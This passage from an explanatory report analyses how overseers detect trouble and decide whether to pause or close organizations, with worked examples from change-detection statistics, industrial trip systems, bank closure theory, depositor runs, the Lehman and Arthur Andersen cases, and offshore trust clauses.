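Wald's test suits an organization that is either sound or unsound throughout. Most overseers watch organizations that start out sound and may go bad later, and the test's running total of evidence works poorly for them. In the bank example, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by 2.9 with each alarm and falls by 2.25 with each clean result. Ten clean results would leave the total at −22.5. If the bank then went bad, it would take eight alarms in a row just to bring the total back above zero.

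E. S. Page, a British statistician, solved this in 1954 by never letting the total fall below zero. If ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the newest observation alone, the rule is

new total = max(old total + ℓ, 0),

and the overseer raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level b. However long the clean record, the bank's next two alarms take the total from 0 to 5.8.

A lower b detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated noisy data whose average rose after 500 observations by a tenth of the typical size of the noise, too little to see by eye. With b at 2, Page's rule detected the change 60 observations after it happened. With b at 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it raised a false alarm at observation 112. When false alarms are rare, their formula for the delay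 implies that a change a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to detect.

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev's rule works directly with the probability p that the change has already happened. If ρ is the chance of a change in any one period, the overseer first raises p to allow for a change since the last observation:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ.

It then applies Bayes' rule. If the new observation is R times as likely after a change as before one,

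new p = qR/(qR + 1 − q).

It raises an alarm when p reaches a fixed level. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this rule minimizes

average delay + λ × probability of a false alarm,

where λ is the cost of a false alarm, measured in periods of delay. The alarm level is therefore a threshold like the one in the previous section, except that the cost of a miss builds up with every period that the overseer fails to act.

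When each observation is informative, avoiding false alarms takes little extra time. In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, with a change as large as the typical noise and ρ at 1%, accepting a 12% chance of a false alarm gave an average delay of 7 observations. Cutting that chance to 0.56% lengthened the delay to 14, and a further tenfold cut lengthened it only to 19. An overseer that receives a reading every minute can wait until it is very sure, but one that relies on quarterly bank reports would need three and a half years to collect 14 of them.

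Unlike Page's rule, Shiryaev's requires an estimate of how often organizations go bad. In their basic form, both rules require the overseer to know what the data look like before and after a change, which is difficult if managers are disguising the data. Page's rule suits alarms that someone can check and reset, since its users measure false alarms by their frequency over a long period of monitoring, but closing an organization cannot be undone. Both rules are therefore better suited to deciding when to pause an organization than when to close it, and an overseer could set a low threshold for a pause and a much higher one for closure.

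### Trip systems in industry

Chemical plants and power stations have long used automatic pauses. A trip system shuts down equipment when its sensors detect danger, such as too much pressure in a vessel. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish between failing to act when the system should and acting when there is no need. Engineers call the second failure a spurious trip. It stops production, and the shutdown and restart can themselves be hazardous because they take the plant through temperatures and pressures that don't occur in steady running.

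Engineers control both kinds of failure by choosing how many sensors must agree. The engineering consultancy Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists four common arrangements. Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing real danger and a 1% chance of indicating danger when there is none, and that the sensors fail independently:

| What causes a trip | Chance of missing real danger | Chance of a spurious trip |
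|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring both of two sensors to agree is cheap and nearly eliminates spurious trips, so managers may favour it. But Kenexis warns that this arrangement is twice as likely as a single sensor to miss real danger. Requiring two of three sensors to agree is much better than a single sensor at avoiding both errors, but Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* notes that it is the most complex and costly of the four arrangements. Compared with tripping on either of two sensors, requiring two of three misses danger three times as often but, with the figures in the table, causes about one sixty-seventh as many spurious trips. Tripping on either of two is better only if pL is at least about 99 times (1 − p)V.

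These figures depend on the sensors failing independently. If one failure in ten affects all three sensors at once, a two-of-three system misses danger about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as the table shows. AIChE's *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021), a chemical engineering conference abstract, reports that many plants adopted two-of-three voting to reduce spurious trips, and that some then used the same sensors to control the process without really analysing the combination. A fault in shared sensors could both push the process towards danger and hide the danger from the trip system.

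Designers also have to decide what happens when the voting breaks down. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a gas turbine that shut down after one of its three safety controllers failed, although its two-of-three design should have tolerated that loss. Such systems tolerate a failure only while the remaining controllers are synchronized and communicating reliably. Otherwise, they shut the equipment down. That is a sensible default for a turbine, which can usually restart. If an overseer's only power is to end an organization, the same default would destroy a sound organization because two inspectors had lost contact with each other.

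## The threat of closure as an incentive, and why it is doubted

Unlike a turbine with a trip system, a manager can be deterred by the threat of a shutdown. The power to close an organization may therefore do most of its good before anyone uses it, by making misconduct too risky. That depends on what managers would lose in a closure and whether they believe the overseer would carry it out.

### When the threat deters

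Let B be what a manager gains by misbehaving, and W what the manager would lose if the overseer closed the organization. An alarm sounds with probability d if the manager misbehaves and f if not. After an alarm, the overseer follows through and closes the organization with probability k. Misbehaving brings in B but costs dkW on average. Behaving well costs fkW, because of false alarms. Good conduct therefore pays only if

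(d − f)kW ≥ B.

For the bank test in the earlier sections, d is 90% and f is 5%. If W is 100, an overseer that always follows through can deter any misconduct worth up to 85 to the manager. If it follows through one time in five, it deters only misconduct worth up to 17.

False alarms weaken the threat because they also punish managers who behave. Adding a percentage point of false alarms weakens deterrence as much as losing a percentage point of detection. If the supervisor loosens its test so that it catches 96% of misconduct but flags 15% of sound banks, it misses less than half the misconduct it missed before, but the largest gain from misconduct it can deter falls from 85 to 81.

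Repeated reviews make this much worse. If an overseer reviews every organization each quarter, wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones and closes every one it flags, only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of the sound ones will still be open after ten years. Managers who expect this have less future income to lose. Take a manager who earns one unit a quarter from the organization and discounts future earnings by 2% a quarter. With no false alarms, those earnings are worth 50 units, and a 90% chance of detection deters misconduct that would gain the manager up to 45. With the 5% false-alarm rate, they are worth about 14 units, and the threat deters only misconduct that would gain up to about 12.

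W, the manager's own loss from closure, may have little to do with V, the value that closure destroys. Closing a hospice could leave hundreds of patients without care but cost its director only a few months' salary. Employers can raise W by paying well. In the theory of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), firms that find shirking particularly costly offer higher wages so that their workers have more to lose. W also shrinks as an organization gets into trouble. Once a bank's capital is gone, its owners lose almost nothing more if it closes, so they may gamble on a recovery with depositors' money.

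### Cutting off funds

Lenders can also end a business, by refusing to finance it. Stiglitz and Weiss (1983), in *Incentive effects of terminations*, analysed lenders who deny further credit to borrowers who default. This threat can discourage a borrower from gambling with the first loan, but only if the lender would charge little enough for a second loan to leave the borrower some profit.

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, showed that the threat also has a weakness that rivals can exploit. For example, a firm might cost an investor 10 a year to run for two years and take in either 100 or nothing each year, with equal probability. The manager can hide the income and report a bad year. If the investor stops funding after any reported bad year, a manager who has taken in 100 will hand over up to 50 to keep the firm going,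 because the second year is worth 50 on average. The investor can then make a profit on average. But half of such firms really do have a bad first year, and the investor closes them even though each would take in 50 on average in the second year at a cost of 10.

A rival can cut its prices to make a bad year more likely, which can lead the investor to close the firm. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, the best contract therefore makes funding somewhat less conditional on performance, which deters rivals but gives managers more room to cheat. Overseers face a similar problem when a competitor can trigger an alarm by filing a complaint.

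The investor's threat also works only if the manager needs the investor's money. A manager who has hidden 100 could pay for the second year without the investor. *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting* points out that this is a real possibility in credit markets where lenders have little legal protection, because borrowers can keep what they borrowed and invest it.

Some managers accept the threat voluntarily. Grossman and Hart (1982), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives*, studied how the risk of bankruptcy affects managers of companies with many small shareholders. Managers who take on debt become more likely to lose their jobs if they perform poorly. Investors who understand this will pay more for the shares.

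### Why an overseer may not follow through

Once the harm is done, closing the organization may help nobody. Suppose that misconduct at a hospital has already done 60 units of harm to patients and will do another 10 before the new management stops it. Closing the hospital would destroy 100 units of value. The overseer had good reason to announce that it would close any hospital where this happened, but it now has good reason to relent. This is called time inconsistency, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out. Managers can foresee this, so they may never believe the announcement.

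If the threat of closure deters misconduct, it also weakens the case for closing flagged banks. Suppose trouble at banks came only from misconduct, and the threat cut the share of troubled banks from 1% to 0.1%. A flagged bank would then have less than a 2% chance of being in trouble, far below the 10% threshold, so a supervisor who judged each case on its merits would leave it open. Managers would notice, and some would start misbehaving again. In theory, the share of troubled banks settles at about 0.6%, where the supervisor is indifferent between closing a flagged bank and leaving it open. If B is 20 and W is 100, the supervisor then closes about 24% of flagged banks, which is just enough to make managers indifferent between behaving and misbehaving. To push misconduct lower, the supervisor would have to close banks whose chance of being in trouble is below the threshold.

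Harsher penalties do not always solve this. *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory* (Bolton, 1986) examines an employer who can investigate an employee after the work is done. If investigations are error-free and the employer can commit to them in advance, the harshest possible penalty deters best. But Bolton found that the best penalty is limited when investigators make mistakes and the employer cannot commit to investigating. Most overseers that can close organizations face both problems.

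In *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, Mailath and Mester (1994) applied this reasoning to bank regulators. In their model, the regulator closes a bank only if closing it is the better choice at the time, and the bank takes this into account when it chooses its risks. Shapiro and Skeie (2012) note in *Information Management by Bank Regulators* that the regulator in this model has full information. Better inspections would therefore not help.

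The threat of closure can fail when closing a bank costs the regulator more than leaving it open. For example, if closure costs 30 and leaving the bank open with risky loans costs 20 on average, the regulator will leave it open, so the bank makes the risky loans. If closure cost only 15, the regulator would close a bank that made risky loans, so the bank would make safe ones and no closure would be needed. When closure costs 30, the bank can take any risk that costs the regulator less than 30 on average, and the regulator could supervise it for years without ever having enough reason to close it.

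### Banks that fail together

The cost of closing one bank can depend on how many others are failing. In *Too many to fail* (2007), Acharya and Yorulmazer show that when few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator does better to rescue some or all of them. This gives banks a reason to make similar loans, so that any failures happen at the same time.

For example, suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If they lend to unrelated industries, each has a 9% chance of failing alone, in which case the regulator closes it, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If they make identical loans, they can only fail together, and the regulator rescues them when they do. Neither bank then faces closure, but the chance of a banking crisis in which both fail rises to 10%.

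Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large banks, because a large bank may be rescued even if it fails alone.

Kasa and Spiegel (2008), in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, give a more favourable reason for leniency when many banks are in trouble. A regulator can see how much a bank's assets exceed its debts, but not how much of that is due to good management rather than luck. Comparing the bank with the industry average removes the effect of luck that all banks share, such as a change in interest rates. A rule that closes banks well below the average is therefore stricter in good years and more lenient in bad ones. In their model, managers make the same effort under this rule as under a fixed standard, at a lower cost to taxpayers.

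Their regulator is also tempted to break its word, in this case by being too harsh. Once banks have made their loans, it would like to close the unlucky ones before they gamble on a recovery. Managers would then learn that effort does not protect them from being closed for bad luck.

Kasa and Spiegel examined more than 12,000 American banks between 1992 and 1997, and found that both a bank's own condition and the average condition of banks in its state helped predict whether it would close. This fits their theory, but it also fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's, since buyers are scarce when a state's banks are weak. Leniency in bad years supports good conduct if regulators are comparing banks to judge their managers, but it rewards herding if regulators are lenient because they cannot find buyers. Comparing banks could also encourage herding, because a bank that copies the others cannot fall far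 below the average, though Kasa and Spiegel doubt that competing banks could sustain it.

Leniency can even be part of the best plan from the start. In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, Kocherlakota and Shim (2005) model banks that lend to entrepreneurs for long-term projects, with property or other assets as collateral. An entrepreneur can run off with the project at any time but loses the collateral by doing so. If the collateral loses its value, running off becomes attractive, which puts the bank in trouble. Depositors can also withdraw their money. Kocherlakota and Shim find that the regulator should plan to forbear if a collapse in collateral value is unlikely enough, and to close troubled banks promptly if it is likely enough.

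This result can be understood by treating forbearance as insurance, which is cheap to provide against a rare event and expensive against a common one. A regulator that leaves banks open after a freak collapse in property prices may therefore be following a sensible plan, and outsiders cannot tell this from weakness based on one decision. But the probability of a collapse is fixed in the model. If banks respond to expected leniency by all lending against the same kind of property, as Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument suggests they might, a collapse would do more damage, and the plan might stop being sensible.

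### Making the threat believable

An overseer can bind itself with a fixed rule. Mester (2025), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists time inconsistency among the problems central banks face when they lend in a crisis, and recommends that they spell out their rules in advance. Since 1991, American law has set capital levels at which regulators must act against a bank. Kasa and Spiegel think that such laws provide some commitment even when they contain generous exceptions.

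A strict rule can also give managers more reason to hide trouble. Kasa and Spiegel cite work by Aghion, Bolton and Fries, who argue that strict closure policies can discourage managers from reporting honestly what their bank's assets are worth. If a new rule raises the chance of follow-through from 50% to 100%, but concealment cuts the chance of detection from 90% to 40%, the largest gain the overseer can deter falls from 42.5 to 35 (with f still at 5% and W at 100).

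If the decision is delegated to a body tough enough to carry out the threat, that body would also close banks on very weak evidence. In the hospital example, closure destroys 100 units to prevent 10, so only a body that gave V less than a tenth of its true weight would go through with it. Where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that body's threshold for closing a bank would be about 1% instead of 10%. A legislature could limit the damage by letting the tough body act only after someone else has established the facts.

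*An Analysis of Closure Policy under Alternative Regulatory Structures*, a Bank of Canada paper, compares a single authority with a split between a supervisor that closes banks and a deposit insurer that handles the closed banks at the lowest cost. It assumes that the closure decision is credible, so it offers no evidence that dividing the work makes the threat more credible.

A reputation for toughness can make closure worthwhile for an overseer that expects to be around for a long time. Closing the hospital would do 90 units more harm than good. But if the reputation prevents 5 units of harm a year, and the overseer discounts the future at 4% a year, it is worth 125 units, so closure is worthwhile. For an official who will leave in two years and cares only about results before then, it is worth less than 10. Regulators also need different reputations with different people. *Information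 Management in Banking Crises* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2013) describes a regulator whose depositors may run if they doubt that it will support a bank, while banks may take too much risk if they are sure that it will.

Making closure less damaging avoids some of these difficulties, because it removes the reason to relent. The protection should go to customers and other bystanders, since protecting managers would lower W as well as V. When many banks fail at once, a regulator could lend to the surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones. In *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this works as well as a rescue once banks have failed, and gives banks better incentives beforehand because it rewards survivors. However, making closure less damaging requires preparation for failures that may never happen. It also lowers the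 threshold for closure, so the overseer will rightly close more organizations that turn out to be sound.

A regulator can also try to prevent the situation in which it would relent. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, start from a model in which costly bankruptcies discipline managers, but a government that cannot commit to letting firms fail will buy up the debts of struggling ones. They show that limiting how much firms may borrow relative to their value can remove the government's reason to step in, though the limits apply to careful firms too.

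### A ladder with closure at the top

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. They drew the regulator's responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. They argued that a regulator whose only sanction is revoking a licence will rarely find it politically possible to do so, and that companies know this.

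The deterrence condition supports graduated penalties. If the overseer would follow through on closure only 10% of the time, threatening a loss of 100 deters gains of up to 8.5. A fine of 40 that it imposes 90% of the time deters gains of up to about 31. Closure is still useful against organizations that will not pay the fine. By the time an organization has ignored a warning, a fine and a suspension, the overseer has much better evidence that it is dangerous and likely to remain so. This raises both p and L, giving the overseer more reason to carry out the final threat than it had at the beginning.

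Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that escalating sanctions step by step is unsuitable where the danger is catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to go straight to a severe one. They add that a company may respond less to the regulator than to its own culture or competitors, and that it is hard to return to persuasion after punishment has damaged the relationship. Yeung (2004), in *Securing Compliance*, is concerned that it may be unfair to penalise two companies differently for the same offence because one was more cooperative afterwards.

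Climbing the ladder also takes time, as it did at United Fidelity. If losses grow quickly, an overseer may do better to start higher up, or to pause the organization while investigating.

### Arthur Andersen and the fear of corporate collapse

Criminal prosecution can close a company even when the formal penalty is small. In 2001 Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, paid $7 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, over its audits of Waste Management. Andersen also audited the energy company Enron, and its staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. Federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002. Clients began leaving before the trial, a jury convicted Andersen in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August.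 The court later fined it $500,000, a trivial sum for a firm that had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The ruling did not establish that the firm was innocent, and the government did not try the case again. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. Most of the people who had lost their jobs had never worked on Enron's accounts, so the threat of closure could have done little to improve their conduct.

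Andersen's collapse also made it harder to threaten the remaining firms with closure, because only four could still audit the largest companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million and a promise of reform. A conviction might have left only three firms. This resembles the problem of too many failing banks, except that an earlier closure had caused the shortage of substitutes.

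Prosecutors may have put too much weight on the Andersen case. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2013) examined public companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. He concluded that fear of destroying a company was a poor reason to avoid prosecuting it.

The finding is good evidence that conviction does not usually put a public company out of business. It is weaker evidence that the companies prosecutors spared would have survived conviction, because prosecutors were probably more willing to convict companies they expected to survive. Andersen was a partnership, outside the group Markoff studied, and it was unusually fragile because its business depended on trust in its honesty and SEC rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies. A manufacturer with a criminal record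 can still sell its products, so a conviction is closer to a fine than to closure, and prosecutors can threaten conviction more believably.

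## How depositors, creditors and managers move first

Anyone who can leave or prepare before an overseer acts has a reason to do so, which this report calls pre-emption. Arthur Andersen's clients, for example, left before the verdict. Depositors pre-empt by withdrawing, creditors by cancelling contracts, and managers by hiding losses or taking money out. Each may be acting sensibly, but together they can destroy an organization that the overseer would have left alone.

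### A depositor's choice

In *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, Schilling (2022) models depositors who know in advance how large a run the regulator will tolerate. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each of whom may withdraw $70 now. The bank has invested everything in one risky asset, which pays $25,000 with probability q and nothing otherwise if held to the end. Selling the asset now raises only $5,000, enough to pay 71 depositors.

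Nobody knows q, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each depositor has a private and nearly exact estimate of it, while the regulator sees only how many people ask to withdraw. Before any of this happens, the regulator commits to a limit, a, on the share of the asset that the bank may sell to pay withdrawals. Because the limit is set in advance, depositors can learn nothing about the bank's condition from it.

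All the depositors then decide at the same time whether to withdraw. If withdrawals stay below the limit, the bank pays $70 to everyone who asked, and those who stayed share whatever the rest of the asset pays at the end. If withdrawals reach the limit, the regulator stops payments, seizes the rest of the asset and sells it at the same low price. Everyone not yet paid, including people still in the queue, must accept a share of the proceeds. Schilling calls this a mandatory stay. If a is 10%, the bank sells $500 of assets and pays 7 depositors, and the other 93 get about $48 each.

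A depositor's right choice depends on what the others do. A depositor caught in a stay always gets less than $70, so anyone who expects a stay wants to be in the queue, which offers some chance of full payment. Anyone who expects few withdrawals would rather leave their money in, provided that q is high enough.

In equilibrium, all depositors use the same cutoff and withdraw if their estimate of q is below it. Since the estimates are nearly exact, almost everyone withdraws when q is below the cutoff and almost nobody does when it is above. The chance of a run therefore equals the cutoff.

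### Why a strict rule can cause runs

To find the cutoff, consider a depositor whose estimate is exactly there. This depositor can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates, so any number of withdrawals from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. Let D be the $70 deposit, x the share of depositors the bank can pay before the stay, and s what everyone else gets after it. Without deposit insurance, staying and withdrawing are equally attractive when

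q × R = D + (D − s) × ln(1/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm and R is the average payment to someone who stays, if the asset succeeds and no stay occurs. The term D is what the depositor gives up by not withdrawing. The last term is the cost of being caught. It multiplies the loss in a stay, D − s, by a factor that reflects how often a stay occurs and how likely a place in the queue would have been to avoid it.

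A stricter rule has two opposing effects on that last term. It leaves more of the asset for depositors who don't withdraw, so s rises and the loss shrinks. But it imposes the stay after fewer withdrawals, so x falls and ln(1/x) grows. Cutting the limit from 50% to 10% reduces the loss from about $31 to $22, but raises ln(1/x) from 1.0 to 2.6. The term rises from $32 to $57, so depositors need a higher q to be willing to keep their money in. As the rule gets stricter, ln(1/x) can grow without limit, but s can never exceed $50.

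Schilling's formula gives these results for the example:

| Share of the asset the bank may sell | Depositors paid before the stay | Payment to each of the others, if uninsured | Chance of a run, no insurance | Chance of a run, half of each deposit insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | fewer than 1 | $50 | 68% | 63% |
| 10% | 7 | $48 | 52% | 43% |
| 50% | 36 | $39 | 45% | 35% |
| 100% (the regulator never intervenes) | 71 | $0 | 54% | 33% |

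Without insurance, a run is least likely when the regulator lets the bank sell about half the asset before stepping in. Runs become more likely if it steps in earlier or later than that, and a regulator that steps in before the bank has sold about 7% of the asset causes more runs than one that never steps in.

The trouble comes from the value the intervention destroys. Schilling also considers a regulator that keeps the seized asset until the end instead of selling it. If the regulator manages the asset almost as well as the bank would, stricter rules always reduce runs. If it manages the asset much worse, the U-shape returns. In the classic model of Diamond and Dybvig (1983), a regulator can prevent runs entirely by promising to freeze withdrawals early, but in that model the asset is safe and the regulator manages it as well as the bank.

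### What deposit insurance changes

Insurance makes depositors less afraid of a stay. With half of each deposit insured, the chance of a run is lowest, at just under 33%, when the bank is allowed to sell up to about 87% of the asset. This limit is only slightly better than never intervening, but a very strict rule is still far worse than either.

Fewer runs are not always better, because selling the asset early is the right decision when q is below 20% and holding it would bring in less than $5,000 on average. Under the best rule without insurance, depositors run whenever q is below 45%, so they destroy a bank worth keeping whenever q is between 20% and 45%. With full insurance nobody runs, and the bank keeps even the worst assets at the insurance fund's expense. Schilling finds that when insurance is high, the limit that makes runs least likely also minimizes the investment's total value.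 About 59% of domestic deposits in the United States were insured in 2016, which leaves many depositors with a reason to run.

Schilling's conclusions hold only if the bank's assets and debts stay fixed whatever the regulator's rule. A real bank might keep more cash if it expected a strict regulator, or take more risk if it expected a lenient one. The policy advice also depends on details of the model. Schilling (2019), an earlier version of the paper in which the bank borrows against its asset instead of selling it, concluded that the regulator should never intervene when insurance is low. In the later version, some intervention always makes runs less likely than none. In both versions, very early intervention provokes runs.

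### Fees, emergency loans and broken promises

A stay provokes runs because keeping money in the bank becomes much less attractive the moment the stay begins. *Smooth Regulatory Intervention* (Schilling, 2024) shows that a regulator can avoid this with measures that take effect gradually, such as a fee on withdrawals after the first few. Suppose the bank in the example pays the first 7 depositors in full and charges a $10 fee on each later withdrawal. It then sells less of the asset for each withdrawal and can pay 82 people instead of 71. The fee leaves depositors who withdraw worse off and those who stay better off, without a sudden drop for anyone who stays.

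The fee also makes withdrawing more attractive, because it lets the bank survive a larger run and pay more of those who withdraw. Once the run is large enough to exhaust the bank anyway, this added appeal exactly cancels the deterrent effect of a higher fee. Schilling finds that charging the fee sooner works over a wider range of withdrawals than making it larger.

Emergency loans to a bank can make runs more likely. The cash goes to the depositors who withdraw, while the bank repays the loan out of what is left for those who stay. Schilling shows that this happens, even at zero interest, if the loan comes when the bank has already sold most of its assets.

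The case for fees is weaker outside the model, where people can choose when to leave. A fee that starts at a visible threshold gives everyone a reason to leave just before the threshold is reached. Under American rules adopted in 2014, certain money market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts, could charge a fee or suspend withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021) found that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to that threshold. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions.

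Schilling's regulator also follows its announced policy. Matta and Perotti (2024), in *Pay, Stay, or Delay?*, find a similar U-shape when the regulator sells the assets immediately after suspending withdrawals, with runs becoming less frequent and then more frequent as it waits longer to suspend. But if the regulator can choose its response once a run has begun, it sells too much and runs become more frequent. This is another form of time inconsistency, in which depositors run because they expect the overseer to do damage, not because they expect it to relent.

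### Creditors who cancel their contracts

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it had more than 900,000 outstanding derivatives trades, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The standard contract let a counterparty end all its trades at once if either the Lehman company it traded with or the parent that guaranteed that company's debts went bankrupt. The subsidiary that held many of the trades did not file until 3 October, but its counterparties could already end them because the parent had filed. Bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from acting on their own, but Congress had exempted derivatives. By mid-November, counterparties had ended most of the trades.

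Each of Lehman's counterparties had good reasons to end its trades. A company that had used a Lehman contract to protect itself against rising interest rates, for example, needed a new contract with someone who could pay. But the party that ends a trade also calculates what it is worth, and can charge Lehman the cost of replacing it. A counterparty that owed Lehman $10 million might therefore pay only $9.5 million. Lehman also lost trades that had protected it against losses on other trades.

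Bryan Marsal, the restructuring specialist who ran the company in bankruptcy, estimated that a planned filing could have saved creditors as much as $75 billion. That figure covers the whole disorderly collapse, including hurried sales of other assets, so the cancelled trades account for only part of it. It also rests on assumptions about how an orderly bankruptcy would have gone.

Legislators have responded with short stays on cancellation. When the FDIC takes over a bank, counterparties may not end derivatives because of the takeover until 5 p.m. on the next business day. Since 2010 the same rule has applied to other large financial companies that the FDIC takes over under the Dodd-Frank Act. European Union law lets the authority impose a stay until midnight at the end of the business day after it announces the stay. If the authority moves the contracts to a sound buyer or a temporary bank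 in that time, counterparties can no longer cancel because of the takeover. In the United States the FDIC must move all of a counterparty's contracts or none, so it cannot move only the profitable ones.

These stays have large gaps. A counterparty can still cancel if the bank misses a payment. A day or two is very little time to value hundreds of thousands of trades, so the authority needs a buyer or a temporary bank ready before it acts. A court in London also might not enforce an American stay on a contract governed by English law.

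The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) tried to close the last gap by contract. Eighteen large banks signed its first protocol in 2014, agreeing to respect one another's national stays wherever a dispute arose. A 2015 version covered more kinds of contract. The protocols also address a problem seen at Lehman, where the parent's bankruptcy set off cancellations of its subsidiaries' contracts. If the parent enters ordinary American bankruptcy, counterparties must wait 48 hours or until 5 p.m. on the next business day, whichever is later, before cancelling. If the parent's guarantee has passed to a suitable new company by then, they can no longer cancel because of the parent's bankruptcy.

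Many investment funds were reluctant to sign because they would give up a right that protected their clients. So in 2017 American regulators required the largest banks to include the restrictions in their contracts.

A stay has no effect on a counterparty that has already left. In March 2008, while the investment bank Bear Stearns was still open, hedge funds were asking other dealers to take over their trades with it. A counterparty that expects a stay has more reason to leave early, just as Schilling's depositors have more reason to withdraw.

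### Managers who hide losses, gamble or loot

Managers usually learn of trouble first and can delay others finding out, sometimes with the help of accounting rules. A bank that says it will hold a bond to maturity may keep reporting it at roughly the purchase price, even if the market price has fallen. Suppose a bank has $10 million of capital and holds bonds it bought for $100 million but could now sell for only $85 million. Its accounts still look sound. If withdrawals force it to sell a significant part of the bonds, it generally has to revalue the rest too, and its reported capital falls to minus $5 million. *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (Feinstein, Hałaj and Søjmark, 2024) models how depositors' scrutiny and forced sales reinforce each other in such a bank, a problem drawn from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

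Managers can also lend a failing borrower more money so that it can keep paying its old loan. Peek and Rosengren (2005) found that Japanese banks in the 1990s were more likely to increase their lending to financially weak firms, especially when the banks' reported capital was close to the legal minimum. This suggests that fear of the regulator helped drive the lending.

When a bank's capital is gone, its owners may gamble. Suppose a bank owes $105 million to insured depositors and has assets worth $100 million. If the regulator closes it now, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund loses $5 million. The owners could instead make a bet with a 20% chance of gaining $30 million and an 80% chance of losing $20 million. The bet loses $10 million on average. But if it succeeds, the owners have $25 million left after repaying depositors, so the bet is worth an average of $5 million to them.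 It also raises the fund's expected loss from $5 million to $20 million. The depositors have no reason to object because they are insured.

Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) describes owners who would rather let their bank fail, unlike gamblers, who want it to recover. Owners prefer failure when the most they can take out now is worth more than their stake in an honestly run bank. They then don't care whether the bank's loans are good, as long as the loans produce money they can pay themselves at once.

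Suppose a bank lends a developer $20 million against land worth $10 million. The developer hands back $3 million of the loan as fees and early interest. The bank reports this as profit, and the owners pay it to themselves. The developer later defaults, and the bank is left with the land. The owners have gained $3 million and the developer $7 million, while the insurance fund has lost $10 million. The loan never had any chance of paying off. Akerlof and Romer argued that much of the lending by American savings and loan associations in the 1980s, particularly on Texas property, fits this pattern better than it fits gambling, because a gambler has reason to choose projects that might succeed.

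The threat of closure can itself lead owners to loot a bank. If they expect $10 million from running it honestly but could take out $7 million now, looting pays once they think the chance of closure is above 30%, whether or not closure would be justified. A supervisor with a high rate of false alarms could therefore cause owners to loot sound banks, and then cite the banks' condition as proof that its suspicions were right.

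An overseer should respond differently to gambling and looting. Luck may save a gambling bank, so waiting has some value, although the fund bears most of the risk. Waiting at a looted bank only helps the looters, who need new deposits to keep making loans. Very fast growth at a bank with little capital is therefore a reason to limit its deposits and dividends at once, before deciding whether to close it.

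### Trusts that move when a court threatens

Some organizations write pre-emption into their founding documents. In a trust, a trustee holds assets for someone else's benefit, and the deed that creates the trust sets the trustee's powers. Many offshore deeds contain a flight clause, which moves the trust to another country if a named event occurs, such as a coup or a lawsuit. A duress clause requires the trustee to ignore any instruction that a court has forced someone to give.

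In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, sued Denyse and Michael Anderson over an investment fraud sold by telephone. A court ordered them to bring back money from their trust in the Cook Islands. They sent the instruction, but the trust company treated the court order as duress, removed them as co-trustees and refused to send the money. The judge jailed them for contempt. An appeals court upheld this in 1999, finding that they had not shown they were unable to comply. They had designed the obstacle themselves and had kept important powers over the trust.

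Stephan Lawrence, a bankrupt trader whose offshore trust had a similar clause, spent more than six years in a Florida jail for contempt. The judge released him in 2006 after concluding that more jail time would not make him comply.

These clauses move the assets out of the court's reach, but the court can still act against the person. It is also hard to set the threshold for triggering them. A clause that takes effect whenever anyone sues will move the trust over groundless claims, perhaps at great expense. If the clause lets the founder decide when the danger is real, a judge can conclude that the founder is still in control and could bring the money back. No clause can move land or a factory, so flight protects money much better than it protects a hospital or a school.

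### What an overseer can do about it

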